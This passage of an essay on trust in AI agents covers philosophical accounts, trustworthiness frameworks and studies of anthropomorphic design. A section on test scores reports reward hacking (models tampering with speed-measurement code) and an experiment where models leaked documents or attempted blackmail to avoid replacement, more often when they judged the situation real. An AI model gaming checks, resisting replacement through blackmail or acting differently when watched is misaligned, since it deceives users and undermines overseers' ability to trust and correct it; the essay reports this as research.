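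AI fails the other two accounts of trust. It feels nothing, so it can't be moved by the thought that a person is counting on it. It also can't sensibly bear moral responsibility. Ryan compares it to a computer that won't start, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the sofa, all of which can disappoint us but not betray us. He also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines telling a robot chauffeur to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no other choice.

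Ryan's main practical concern is blame. Some writers hold that it would be unfair to blame developers when a machine that learns does something they didn't expect. Ryan replies that companies have always had to make sure their products are safe, and that a carmaker should not be able to avoid responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. He thinks calling AI trustworthy makes it easier for companies to do this, and he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

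### Whether trust needs feelings

Ryan's claim that trust requires feelings in the trusted party is hard to reconcile with his view that people can trust companies, which have no feelings. In his example, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms, but they trust eBay to deal with fraud properly. Ryan mentions two views of this trust, one of which is that it is really trust in the people who work there. But most users couldn't name anyone at eBay, and the whole staff could change in ten years without affecting what users expect of the company. If they do trust it, the more likely reason is that it has obligations to them and can be held responsible for meeting them. Ryan's argument then depends mostly on responsibility rather than feelings.

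The dog is also hard to classify. A blind woman who crosses a busy road behind her guide dog would probably say that she trusts it, and it would be odd to correct her. As far as anyone can tell, the dog cares about her and responds to her depending on it. On an affective account, it seems to be something she can trust, though nobody would hold it morally responsible. Grouping it with the lift hides the fact that something can have feelings without being morally responsible.

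Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and an agent that books trips, answers email and writes code no longer fits that description well. His argument could still apply to such an agent, because a system could in principle handle any task without having feelings or being accountable for what it does.

Agents built on language models more strongly challenge another of Ryan's claims, that when AI seems to react with emotion, it is only giving a predefined, programmed response. This describes a thermostat well but a language model poorly, because developers train the model on examples and often can't predict what it will produce. Suppose the employee adds to her request that she will lose the client if she arrives late. A thermostat can't take in such a message, but the agent may book an earlier flight because of it. The fact that she is counting on the agent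 would then have changed its choice.

This may be the responsiveness that Jones and Pettit had in mind, depending on how much they require. If the agent only has to change what it does in the right way when told about the user's need, current agents have some of it. If losing the client must also matter to the agent, nobody has shown that it does, and the agent's own words are weak evidence because a model trained on human writing would produce concerned sentences either way. The agent may also respond just as readily to its maker's instruction to prefer certain airlines, so its sensitivity to the user's need may not be loyalty to the user.

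The claim that software can't be responsible looks stronger, because being answerable involves more than saying the right things. An agent can explain or apologize, but it has no money to repay the user and no standing to lose.

Even so, speaking of trust in software doesn't necessarily protect developers, because more than one party can be to blame. If a bank's adviser steals from a client, the client can say that the adviser betrayed her, and the bank still has to answer for it. Ryan's point is stronger if it is about rhetoric, because a company in trouble would prefer to talk about what "the AI" did. But the word "reliable" can mislead as well. The agent in the commission case might be very reliable at getting its users to their meetings while overcharging them on every trip.

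### Trust without motives

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts Baier's test but argues that things other than people can pass it. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and survivors of earthquakes say that the ground betrayed them. Nguyen thinks they are describing more than reliance, because earthquake survivors still have to rely on the ground but can no longer walk on it without thinking about it.

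Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A person who trusts her rope is disposed to accept that it will hold and to push away doubts about whether it will, though strong evidence can still overcome both dispositions. Nguyen presents this as a second form of trust, which people often combine with the first, rather than as a replacement for accounts like Baier's. He doesn't think that ropes deserve moral criticism. After another driver hit his car head-on, his opinion of the average driver's good will stayed the same, but he could no longer drive without worrying about what other drivers would do.

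Two people may both skip checking their agent's bookings, though only one of them trusts the agent in Nguyen's sense. The first has worked out that catching the errors isn't worth the effort of a full check, and she would start checking again as soon as the error rate rose. The second, who does trust the agent, no longer thinks about checking. She follows her calendar and would look at the bookings only after missing a meeting.

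Nguyen argues that objects can seem to betray us because we make some of them part of how we act. When the steering on his car fails, he reacts much as he would if he couldn't move his own hand. If a bookshelf collapses, he is only annoyed, because he never acted *through* the shelf. The thermostat seems more like the shelf, because its owner sets it and forgets it. The owner will be furious about the pipe but won't feel that part of himself has failed.

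The shelf is a problem for Nguyen's definition. Most people never question whether their shelves will hold, and they ignore passing doubts about them, so they seem to trust their shelves by that definition. Yet he says they wouldn't feel betrayed if the shelves failed. An unquestioning attitude therefore can't be enough to explain betrayal, and much of the explanation has to come from the idea of making an object part of one's own activity. He allows that this comes in degrees, which helps, but it makes it hard to say where a travel agent falls. Someone who uses it twice a year may regard it the way she regards a shelf, while someone who lets it run her calendar may feel its failures more like failures of her own memory.

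In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also extends trust to objects and surroundings, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. She holds that the most basic trust comes before we can form justified beliefs and needs neither good will nor commitment. This account may fit a child's trust in the floor, but it fits trust in a software agent less well, because an adult can look for evidence about the agent before she lets it use her bank card.

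Researchers who study software have often taken a more practical approach. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo has written about "e-trust", which is trust that develops between parties who interact through digital systems. In her 2010 model of e-trust between artificial agents, an agent scores a possible partner by dividing the partner's successful actions by its total attempts. If the score passes a threshold, the agent delegates to that partner without supervising it. With a threshold of 0.95, a partner that has succeeded 96 times in 100 would qualify. Ryan would still call this reliance, because the calculation doesn't include motives or responsibility.

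The score also depends on what counts as success. If a booking counts as a success whenever the traveller reaches her meeting on time, the agent in the commission case could score a perfect 1.0 while costing the employee 1,000 euros over 20 trips.

Computer ethicists have built on this approach with a model that treats trust as one broad category, in which one party delegates something important to another, at some risk and in the hope of some gain. Either party can be human or artificial, and they can deal with each other in person or electronically, which makes eight kinds of trust. Examples include trust between two people who meet face to face, a person's trust in a web-based travel agent, and a robot's trust in the human in front of it.

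The model gives designers a useful set of cases to consider, but it can't settle the dispute because it assumes that all eight relationships are trust. It does weaken Ryan's warning about blame, because the model's proponents speak freely of trusting artificial agents and still insist that an agent's apparent autonomy doesn't excuse its developers.

### Trusting the people behind the program

Perhaps the puzzle disappears if trust in software is really trust in the people who build and run it. Ryan holds this view, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives a similar explanation of why people feel betrayed by a phone that fails. Everyday practice gives the view some support. Many websites contain a file that asks automated programs to stay out of certain pages. Site owners depend on voluntary compliance, and when a program ignores the file, they complain about the company that runs it.

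The view also implies that, in the commission case, the company betrayed the employee by letting her think the agent was choosing for her when it was partly choosing for the company. Dowling (2003) warned about something similar in *Intelligent agents in an e-literate society*. She observed that "tool" and "agent" are both comforting words, because each suggests that the user is in control, and that an agent can conceal activity that isn't in the user's interest. She compared software agents with estate agents and theatrical agents, who may have to balance the interests of several parties. A house buyer isn't betrayed when the estate agent praises the kitchen if he knows that the agent works for the seller, but the employee hadn't been told that her agent worked partly for the company.

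Baier's example of the shopkeeper helps explain what went wrong. His customers may rely on his wish for profit to make him guard against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this doesn't reduce his profits. As long as honesty is profitable, they can't easily tell whether his goodwill or his wish for profit is protecting them. With a hidden commission, honesty stops being profitable. Pettit gives another reason to expect trouble there. People live up to trust partly because they want to be well thought of, and he doubted that this could work between strangers online, where everyone is in effect invisible. The company's staff may care a good deal about the employee's opinion of them, but she can't judge them on fares she never sees.

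The case is harder without a bad intention. Suppose nobody told the agent to favour airlines that pay commission, but the company trained it partly on how much revenue each booking brought in, and it learned to favour those flights without anyone planning or noticing it. Ryan would still say that the company had breached its users' trust by failing to provide adequate safeguards. That seems right, because a company that rewards revenue and never checks what its agent has learned shows a lack of concern for the people who use it. If the company had checked carefully and still missed the pattern, the charge of betrayal would be much weaker, although the employee would have lost the same 50 euros.

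Nguyen gives two reasons why trusting a thing can't just be a matter of trusting its makers. First, some systems have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them, as in this version of the case. Second, a climber with an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because she needs to know whether this rope will still hold her after all the use it has had. Similarly, the employee can think the company honest and still doubt that its agent understands Portuguese train timetables, so she has to judge the company's honesty and the agent's competence separately.

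### What depends on the answer

The employee can decide how much to delegate without settling this dispute. She can use a less demanding notion of trust, defined as a willingness to depend on another's discretion when one could be harmed. She can trust an agent in this sense without believing that it cares about her. The error rate at which checking its work becomes worthwhile is the same whether she calls her attitude "trust" or "reliance".

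The choice between "trust" and "rely on" matters more after something has gone wrong. The owner of the failed thermostat needs a plumber and a new thermostat. If the company betrayed the employee, she has grounds to demand an explanation and her money back, and another agent from the same company would not remedy the betrayal. If she only relied on a tool that turned out to be poor, she should pick a better one.

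If trustworthiness partly belongs to the company behind an agent, nobody can certify the agent as trustworthy by testing the program alone. An examiner would also have to ask how the company earns its money and what it has promised its users, and check again when either changes. Nguyen points out that a service such as Google Search can change how it works without its users knowing. A company could likewise make its agent favor certain airlines without changing how the booking screen looks.

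The motives of software's makers help to predict its mistakes, so they matter even to someone who is sure that the software itself has no motives. Random errors sometimes favour the employee and sometimes hurt her, and she may notice the ones that hurt her. Errors driven by commission are consistently biased towards the bookings that pay it, but each booking looks fine by itself, so she could take 300 apparently faultless trips without discovering the problem. Somebody who compared a hundred of the agent's bookings with the other fares available at the time could find it in an afternoon.

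## What makes an agent trustworthy

Competence and honesty don't always go together, as in the commission case. Since the 1980s, researchers have made several lists of the properties that make a person or a machine worth trusting. Nearly all the lists include skill, but they differ on how to group the other properties and on whether the properties belong to the machine or to its makers.

In 2000, Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, imagined a refrigerator that orders groceries for its owner. His example helps to compare the lists. If the refrigerator doesn't detect that the milk is running low, or orders it too late, she can't trust it with the shopping because it is incompetent. But if it orders on time from a shop that promotes whichever brand earns the shop most, she may get that brand instead of the one she likes. In that case the refrigerator works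 properly, but honesty and goodwill are missing.

### Skill, honesty and goodwill

The best-known list of what makes someone trustworthy comes from research on organisations. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge whether to trust someone by that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means having the skills to get results in a particular field. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person's motives favour the truster.

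Ability, integrity and benevolence are not enough on their own. A refrigerator with only ability could track the milk perfectly but always buy the brand most profitable to the shop. One with only integrity could stay under its spending limit and report every purchase truthfully, but never detect an empty carton. One with only benevolence could mean well but fail at every task. Philosophers dispute whether software can have goodwill, but the example also works if the goodwill is the manufacturer's.

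Integrity and benevolence are easy to confuse because decent people usually have both. If the owner's doctor has told her to eat less fat, and the refrigerator falsely reports that the shop has run out of butter, it serves her health by lying to her. Another refrigerator might disclose on page one of its terms that it prefers a certain shop's brands and then keep strictly to those terms, which would be honest but do very little for her.

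Singh treated competence as the starting point and described three kinds of trustworthiness. An ethical party holds itself to a higher standard than its contracts require. A supportive party looks out for the interests of those it works with. For instance, it cancels an order as soon as it no longer needs the goods, so that the supplier can use the stock elsewhere. A rational party pursues its own interests, which makes it predictable, and others can influence it by making good behaviour serve those interests.

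An ethical shop can still run out of milk, and a refrigerator that supports everybody it deals with might accept whatever substitute the shop wants to get rid of. Singh offered rationality as a fallback for agents that are neither ethical nor supportive, but it doesn't help much in his own example, because a shop that pushes its most profitable brand is acting rationally.

### Adapting the lists to machines

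The sociologist Bernard Barber divided trust into three expectations in 1983, and Bonnie Muir applied them to machines four years later. People expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to perform their roles competently, and anyone with a duty of care to put other people's interests ahead of their own. For the refrigerator, persistence means that the motor and sensors will work tomorrow as they do today. Persistence is of little use by itself, since a machine can consistently order the wrong milk. The duty of care, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility, matters most where the owner can't judge the work. With a refrigerator, the duty falls on the people who design and run it, who may take it seriously and still ship a faulty sensor.

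In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) described the parts of trustworthiness as three kinds of information a person can have about a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

Suppose the refrigerator has ordered the right amount of milk for fifty weeks. Its performance is excellent, but it simply orders two litres every seven days without checking what is left. When the family goes away for a fortnight, four litres turn up on the doorstep. Someone could have predicted this from the refrigerator's process, but not from its record. A good process, such as weighing the carton, can also give bad results if the scale is broken. And a household refrigerator in an ordinary kitchen is being used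 for exactly its intended purpose, even if its sensor has never worked.

Lee and See matched process to integrity and purpose to benevolence, but neither match is very close. A program that adds 3% to every grocery bill has a simple, regular process that anyone could understand, but it lacks integrity. Purpose corresponds to benevolence only if the designers meant well. If they intended the refrigerator to sell one shop's milk, an owner who uses it as they intended has no reason to feel looked after.

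In 2002, Andrew Patrick, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, proposed a model for software agents in which people accept or reject an agent based on how much they trust it and, separately, how risky it seems to use. In his model, predictable performance, shared values, good communication and a well-designed interface raise trust, while autonomy and requests for personal details raise perceived risk. An owner could therefore trust her refrigerator and still refuse to give it her card number. But several of these factors, such as a well-designed interface, can lead people to trust an agent that doesn't deserve it.

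### The maker as well as the machine

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, divide trustworthiness into only two parts, competence and alignment, but apply both to the assistant and to its developer. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must be competent enough to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to align it with users. One of the paper's examples resembles the commission case, except that the airlines and hotels have paid for access to the user.

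An agent and its developer can fail separately. A developer with good intentions might train a medical assistant on a web forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms, and the assistant would then give convincing but unsafe advice. Manzini and colleagues count this as accidental misalignment, although it could equally be described as the developer's incompetence. Misalignment and incompetence are often hard to tell apart in agents that learn from examples.

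Alignment here covers both integrity and benevolence, so it loses the distinction in the butter example, where the refrigerator acts in the owner's interest but against her wish not to be deceived. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a longer work from the same year, defined alignment trust as trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. The later definition used here has the advantage that it refers to values and interests, so a person can apply it to software without first deciding whether software has motives.

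| Framework | Skill | Rules or method | Whose interests it serves | No clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber (1983), Muir (1987) | Competent performance | Persistence, in part | Fiduciary responsibility | Regularity of nature |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence | None |
| Singh (2000) | Right capabilities | Ethical | Supportive | Rational |
| Patrick (2002) | Predictable performance | Communication, in part | Shared values | Interface design, perceived risk |
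| Lee and See | Performance | Process, in part | Purpose, if the designers meant well | None |
| Manzini and colleagues | Competence | Alignment | Alignment | Separate conditions for the developer |

The entries in the skill column match well. The next column is the least settled because it mixes regular operation, an understandable method and honesty, and a machine can have any one of these without the others. The two-part division into skill and motives also predates Lee and See's three headings. Of the fourteen earlier lists they sorted under those headings, five contained only skill and motives.

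### Trusted to do what?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all trust between people and AI is "contractual", meaning that the person believes the AI will keep to some contract. They say anyone discussing that trust should spell the contract out. It needn't be a legal document. For the owner of a refrigerator that orders groceries, it could be "order milk before it runs out" or "don't favour the shop's own brand". They borrowed the idea from accounts of trust as commitment, such as Hawley's.

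They define an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense, sees some risk, and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract could change how much she trusts it. If she trusts the refrigerator because its screen looks expensive, her trust is unwarranted even if the refrigerator is excellent.

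Stating the contract can change whether a model counts as trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Suppose half the household's milk comes in glass bottles and half in cartons, and the refrigerator is always right about bottles and always wrong about cartons. An owner who knows this pattern can trust it completely with bottles, even though its overall score of 50% would give no reason to trust it with anything.

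However, the definition of trustworthiness requires only that the model be *capable* of keeping the contract, so a refrigerator that could choose brands impartially but doesn't would count as trustworthy. A version in *Trust in AI* (2022) avoids this problem by replacing capability with a score for how likely the model is to succeed on the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. People would then weigh the scores for many contracts, along with the consequences of failure, to decide how much human involvement to keep.

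Suppose the refrigerator scores 0.98 for ordering in time and 0.60 for choosing brands impartially. Averaging these to 0.79 would hide that the owner should let it decide when to buy milk but choose the brand herself. But the scores are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person's belief that an AI will keep its contract can be unrelated to how trustworthy the AI is.

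Singh thought trustworthiness went well beyond complying with contracts, partly because people do so much without them. An agent's owner, for example, wants milk that will last until she has drunk it, but she probably never thought to say so. She could adopt a broader contract, such as "shop the way I would", but nobody knows how to test that properly. A narrow contract is easy to test but leaves out most of what she wants. Delegation always involves some discretion, so at least part of the contract has to stay broad.

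### What a test score leaves out

It is easy to test whether a refrigerator can detect low milk. A tester can put in a hundred containers filled to different levels and count the correct readings. According to Jacovi and colleagues, such a score is reliable evidence only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will meet, conditions don't change much afterwards, and the measure reflects what the contract requires. A refrigerator tested on cartons may fail with oat milk in a jar. These problems are familiar, and more testing usually helps.

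Tests can cover conduct too. To check for favouritism, a tester could offer the refrigerator many pairs of brands in which the more profitable one is worse value, and count how often it picks that one. Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example, testing whether a model performs equally well for people of different races. But a machine that favours a brand could choose fairly during the test and go back to its usual choices afterwards. Tests of skill don't have this weakness, because a machine that can't recognise an empty carton won't manage it just because someone is watching.

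A language model can understand what users want and still do something else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that some of the most capable models of the time had cheated on programming tasks. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might interfere with the code that measured the program's speed. When asked, the models could recognise that users didn't want this, so the cheating didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

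Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment the same month on sixteen models from several developers. Its researchers gave each model access to email at a fictional company, then either set it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans or let it discover that the company intended to replace it. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for instance by leaking documents or trying to blackmail an executive. Direct instructions not to do such things made the behaviour less common but did not end it. One Claude model attempted blackmail far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested.

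Anthropic's scenarios were artificial and left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals, so they don't show how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office. METR's cases are better evidence of that, because nobody had set up a conflict and the models were doing fairly normal technical work. Both results show that a high score for skill is a poor guide to conduct, particularly when an agent can gain by departing from its instructions, but neither implies that capable models generally behave badly.

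Jacovi and colleagues separate trust based on a model's record from trust based on its visible reasoning, much as patients may trust a doctor for years of correct diagnoses or for citing respectable studies. If the refrigerator's reasoning is visible, the owner could see that it looks up the shop's profit margin before choosing a brand. This helps only if the owner can follow the reasoning and the reasoning actually produced the choice.

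Manzini and colleagues also want evidence from outside the program, about the developer's practices and the regulators and other third parties who provide oversight. But they accept that such evidence can only signal trustworthiness, not prove it.

### Who checks the work, and who uses it next

How much of each property an agent needs depends on what happens to its work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) bases a classification for programming agents on this idea. It distinguishes *assistive* trust, where a person keeps control before the agent's output takes effect, from *delegated* trust, where the agent changes code or runs tools on its own responsibility. It also distinguishes *process* trust, which covers repeated rounds of writing, testing and revising, from *propagated* trust, where other people or agents build on the output after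 the exchange ends.

If a developer reads a small bug fix before accepting it, the main questions are whether it works and whether it fits the rest of the program, and she will probably notice if it doesn't. If an agent adds the same code without review, a subtle mistake may stay hidden until the product fails in front of customers. It then matters much more how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it.

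An agent's assumptions can propagate into later work. Suppose one agent drafts a design, a developer approves it, and a second agent writes thousands of lines of code from it. An assumption that was harmless while the design was under discussion is now built into the product. The developer may never look at the design again, but she still depends on it through the second agent's code. V and colleagues compare this to Ken Thompson's compiler, whose users depended on earlier work they couldn't inspect.

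They list five properties to look for: whether the output does the job, whether it fits the actual project, whether someone can check it, whether the agent gives consistent results, and how serious its failures are. The properties depend on one another. For instance, checking a single run shows little if the agent may behave differently on the next.

The classification has two weak points. First, crossing its two distinctions ought to give combinations such as "delegated and propagated", which describes unreviewed code that other agents then build on. But the paper's worked example gives each relationship only one of the four labels, so the most worrying combination has no name. Second, the paper leaves out ethical alignment on the grounds that it concerns an agent's conduct in general rather than any particular act of relying on it. The cheating that METR found is hard to fit into that view.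 A developer who depends on a speed measurement is relying on the agent for something specific, and the agent's conduct is what lets her down. A thorough check might catch the tampering, but she would have to know to look for it. The paper presents its proposal as conceptual and does not test it.

### Whether anyone has tested the frameworks against each other

Most of the experiments examine what people base their trust on, not what makes an agent deserve it. Muir later ran experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the overall results. This supports putting skill first, but it is weak evidence against the other parts, because such automation has little opportunity to be dishonest.

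Researchers have also compared two questionnaires meant to measure trust in automation. Eric Chancey and colleagues had adapted one to cover performance, process and purpose, and the answers did separate into those three groups. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues had developed the other from data rather than from that theory, and its answers separated into trust and distrust. Scores on the two were only weakly related, so two experiments that both report a rise in "trust" may have measured different things.

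*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) divides trust in AI mainly into performance trust and moral trust. Moral trust includes whether an AI seems ethical and sincere, and sincerity has become more relevant now that chatbots have a reputation for making things up. The paper reports that earlier research often doesn't separate performance from morality, although pooled results suggest that both affect how much people trust AI. The two can differ, as with autonomous weapons, which people strongly distrust, largely on moral grounds, even though such weapons might be more efficient than soldiers.

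Many studies are also flawed because the participants had nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven collections of language tasks used to study explanations of AI decisions, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to be a meaningful question. By their definition, asking people whether they trust a program with a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

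No study seems to have rated a set of agents by each framework and then checked which ratings best predict harm to users. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a procedure that could help, in which researchers measure people's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model is, and measure their trust again. With a few hundred smart refrigerators and the owners' consent to unspecified changes, researchers could make the milk sensor less accurate in some homes and introduce a bias towards one brand in others. Owners with bad sensors would probably lose trust within two weeks. Owners of the biased refrigerators might trust them as much as before, in which case their trust in the refrigerators' impartiality was never warranted, even before the bias was introduced.

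## What presenting software as a being does to trust

A manufacturer could give the smart refrigerator a name and a cheerful voice, and program it to call itself "I". These features might lead the owner to trust it more, but they wouldn't make it any better at detecting an empty carton or any fairer in choosing brands.

Designers have often assumed that people will depend more on software if it is presented as a being, which some hoped for and others worried about. People do treat programs like people in some ways, but they don't always depend on them more as a result.

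### Whether people are polite to computers

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people apply social rules to computers. One of their best-known experiments, which Nass, Steuer and Tauber published in 1994, examined whether people would be as tactful with a computer as they are with a person. A student, for example, usually gives a kinder answer about a lesson to the teacher who taught it than to somebody else.

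In the procedure Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, each participant used a computer to read 20 facts about American culture and take a 12-question test. The computer then marked the answers and displayed praise for its own teaching. Every participant received the same score, eight out of 12, whatever they had answered. Participants then rated the computer on adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair". Some entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical one in the next room. The computer had no face or voice, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I".

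Each group had only ten people. Those who gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them averaged 5.6, and those who used another computer next door averaged 4.5. The choice of computer accounted for about 36% of the variation in ratings, a very large effect for such a small change.

Reeves and Nass concluded that everyone responds socially to media, automatically and without realising it. They reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so a few decades of experience with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 by repeating the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. Both groups averaged 5.7, and the effect size (*d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) was close to zero, at −0.03.

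Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Alternatively, she says, participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data. The scores are compatible with this, since both of her groups were about as generous as the polite group in 1994. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect but that people aged 43 to 51 still do. If familiarity is the reason, it must be familiarity from an early age, because most people in their forties have used computers for decades.

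Findings on robots also cast doubt on the effect. In *One size fits all?*, participants did not show robots the same consideration they show other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* nevertheless predicts that the effect will hold for language models, because they are still fairly new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer.

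Even if it does hold, politeness is different from trust. The employee could thank her travel agent warmly after every trip and still check each booking.

### What a human face promises

A manager explaining a job to an assistant looks for a nod or a puzzled expression. Milewski and Lewis, who studied the drawbacks of delegation, argued that human-like cues could similarly help people judge how competent a software agent is and whether it has understood them. With such cues, the employee might notice a misunderstanding about Lisbon before the agent paid for anything.

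Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, thought such cues were more likely to mislead. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), he observed that when a program recognises spoken words, people assume it understands language, which is much harder. A human face with suitable expressions and fluent speech would raise their expectations further. He imagined an advertisement for a travel-booking program called Helena, "your friendly agent". Customers would expect Helena to understand what travellers want, though the program might only be able to fill in dates.

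Whether a cue helps depends on what produces it. A human assistant usually looks puzzled because she is puzzled. If designers made an agent look puzzled whenever it found two possible addresses for the client, the employee would learn something useful from its face, but she would learn nothing from a face that nodded at every request. Fluency is harder to interpret. A fluent, relevant reply from a person is decent evidence that he understood the question, but a language model can reply just as fluently after misreading the date.

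Some of Norman's contemporaries thought it immoral to give software a human appearance at all. Norman saw no moral problem as long as nobody was deceived, but he advised designers to let people turn the human features off.

Erickson describes people who read a good deal into very simple characters. In the Guides project, high-school students explored an encyclopaedia of early American history with the help of stock figures such as an inventor and a preacher. Each guide was only an icon that suggested articles related to the one on the screen. When the preacher led one student to an article on Illinois and she couldn't see why, she grew angry and felt that the guide had betrayed her. When a software bug made another guide disappear, a student concluded that it "got mad" and wondered whether it would return if he followed its next suggestion. Erickson doubted that anyone would have thought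 this about a vanished window.

These are anecdotes, and the project had no comparison group. In a study that did have one, people who answered survey questions read out by a talking face spent more time, wrote more comments and made fewer errors than people who answered the same questions as text. A stern face, which differed from a neutral one only in the inner ends of its eyebrows, drew longer and more careful answers, but people liked it less. So a cue that makes people more careful can also make a program less pleasant to use, and a company that wants satisfied customers may well choose the friendlier face.

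Erickson also thought that a well-chosen character could lower expectations. If a program looks like a dog, people may expect it to fetch the newspaper but not to have opinions about the news. These limited expectations would suit a program with narrow abilities. Norman's warning therefore applies more to human characters than to animate characters in general.

### Whether human-like cues change trust

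In 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues published three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an animated character or a human. As the advice gradually became less reliable, trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers called "trust resilience". When the advisers also tried to repair trust in human-like ways, most of the difference in trust between them disappeared.

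More resilient trust isn't always better. It might have helped the DowQuest users who gave up too soon, but in these experiments the advice was getting worse. If the company behind the travel agent replaced its model with a weaker one, a friendly face might keep the employee from noticing for several trips.

More recent experiments tried to separate the effect of a voice from that of the word "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". The spoken version seemed more human. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two variations with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to a summary by Google Research,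 people also thought the system was more accurate when it spoke, while "I" had no general effect. This is a fairly clear case of trust rising for a bad reason, since speaking an answer aloud doesn't make it more accurate.

The weak result for "I" is interesting because chatbots use the word so much. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in conversations with several models. First-person pronouns were so much more common than other signs of personhood that the paper plots them separately to keep its charts readable. People may have heard "I" from software so often that they no longer notice it.

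The largest of these experiments, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found that human-like design had almost no effect on trust. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a version of GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. All knew it was a language model. The most human-like version had a first name and a human emoji, used slang, varied the speed of its replies and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

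People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like than the second on a five-point scale. They then played a paid trust game, deciding how many of up to 100 points to entrust to a partner. The amounts they gave the two versions were almost identical (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The human-like version did hold their attention more, as they sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25).

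Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. People may base their trust mostly on how competent and intelligent a chatbot seems, and the human-like design did not make this one seem more so. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish believing that a model has experiences, such as emotions, from believing that it has intelligence, such as the ability to plan. So the employee could think her agent has feelings and still doubt that it can read a timetable.

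The main risk in the trust game is that the partner will be unfair, so the game shows little about whether people would trust a chatbot to book the right flight. The conversations were also short and written, and nothing important depended on them. There may also be differences between countries that the average doesn't show. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like version, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one that had the name and slang without the added warmth. These results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

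*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, did find a link between warmth and trust. It analysed over 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels without necessarily sharing the feeling) both predicted how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but did not reliably predict how human a chatbot seemed.

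The two studies' results may differ because of how many chatbots each participant used. Kadambi's participants had at least 17 interactions each on average, so they could probably compare warm chatbots with cold ones. Schimmelpfennig's participants used only one version, as will most people who use a travel agent.

Wording can also affect particular parts of trust, such as how benevolent a source seems. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people rated the source of feedback as more benevolent when the wording was polite, though they thought a chatbot less benevolent than a human teacher. Someone who relies on an agent's goodwill because it is polite could easily be mistaken, since the agent in the commission case could be polite and still overcharge her.

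Expressed confidence is also a human-like cue, but unlike a name or a face, it concerns a particular answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty. This can help when an agent says "I'm not sure this is the right address" mainly when the address is wrong, because the employee can then focus her checking on those trips. If the agent sounds equally sure about everything, its tone doesn't help her decide which trips to check.

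### Calling the same program a tool or a companion

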